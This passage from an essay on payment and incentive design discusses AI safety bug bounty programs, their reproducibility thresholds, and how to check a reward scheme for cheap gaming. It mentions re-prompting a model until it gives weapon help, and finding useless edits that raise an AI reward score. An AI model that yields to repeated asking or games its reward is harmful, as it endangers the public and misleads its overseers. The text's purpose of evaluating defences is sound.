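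A payer can answer some of these objections by publishing every possible measure and the odds of each, and keeping only the result of the draw secret. Unannounced inspections already work like this, since the people being inspected know what the inspector will look for but not when she will come.

### The cost of strict acceptance rules

A payer that rejects anything doubtful will pay for fewer easily produced units, but may also miss the units it most wants. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this complaint about the rewards that AI companies offer for finding dangerous behaviour in their systems.

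The post criticises OpenAI for requiring that a reported failure be reproducible at least 50 per cent of the time. According to the post, OpenAI has rewarded six reports since July 2025, and its average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for new ways around its safeguards, but only to people with relevant experience who sign a confidentiality agreement. Google pays up to $20,000, but not for persuading a model to produce forbidden content.

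The argument against the 50 per cent rule is that a single failure can do serious harm. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon can keep asking until the model gives it. A high failure rate shows that a problem is real, but it is a poor measure of how serious the problem is. If an AI agent deletes a user's files in 1 per cent of requests of a certain kind, and 10,000 people make such a request each day, 100 of them lose their files. The rule would exclude this failure but accept a trivial one that happens every time.

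OpenAI's rule is less strict than this suggests. As the post acknowledges, the company also says it accepts occasional failures if their impact is high and the researcher shows they weren't a fluke. The small number of rewards doesn't prove that the rule is too strict. The writer thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, though too few people may know about the programme, or the company may be reluctant to pay.

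The post suggests a much lower threshold, or even accepting a single occurrence. That would be risky, because anyone can run a model repeatedly until it does something odd. Suppose a minor fault appears once in 10,000 attempts and each attempt costs a cent. Finding it costs $100 on average, so a guaranteed payment of $250 would let people profit from collecting such faults, and companies would have the same problem as curl.

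The company would do better to let researchers report rare failures, provided they state how often each one occurs and submit a record of every attempt. The company can then test the claim. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure at least once, it needs 5 attempts if the failure occurs half the time, 299 if it occurs 1 per cent of the time, and 2,995 if it occurs 0.1 per cent of the time. At ten cents an attempt, these tests cost $0.50, about $30 and about $300. Spending $300 is too much for a minor fault, but very little for one that could help someone build a weapon. The standard of proof should therefore depend on how much harm the failure could do.

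### What to check before offering a payment

Anyone who had worked out the cheapest way to earn the payment for one unit could have foreseen much of the trouble described so far. A designer can do this before launch in six steps.

1. Write down exactly what will earn the payment, such as "a tail" or "two photographs five hours apart". Ignore what the unit is supposed to mean.
2. List ways to obtain it without serving the goal, including manufacturing, faking, relabelling and splitting. Offer a few outsiders a small prize for finding a cheaper way. For an AI system's reward, edit some sample answers and see which useless changes raise the score.
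3. Price the cheapest method in time and money, then price it again for someone with a script, a chatbot or a breeding stock. If it costs more than the payment, cheap units aren't worth producing.
4. If it costs less, calculate what share of cheap units an auditor would have to catch. Then mix some cheap units with genuine ones and see whether an auditor can tell them apart. If she can't, change the unit, because neither more inspections nor larger fines will help.
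5. Estimate how many units people would produce without the payment, and divide the total cost by the number of extra units. This would have warned the army about its pigs.
6. Find a measure of the goal that recipients can't influence and take a first reading before any money changes hands. Set a limit on spending, and decide in advance what later reading would end the scheme.
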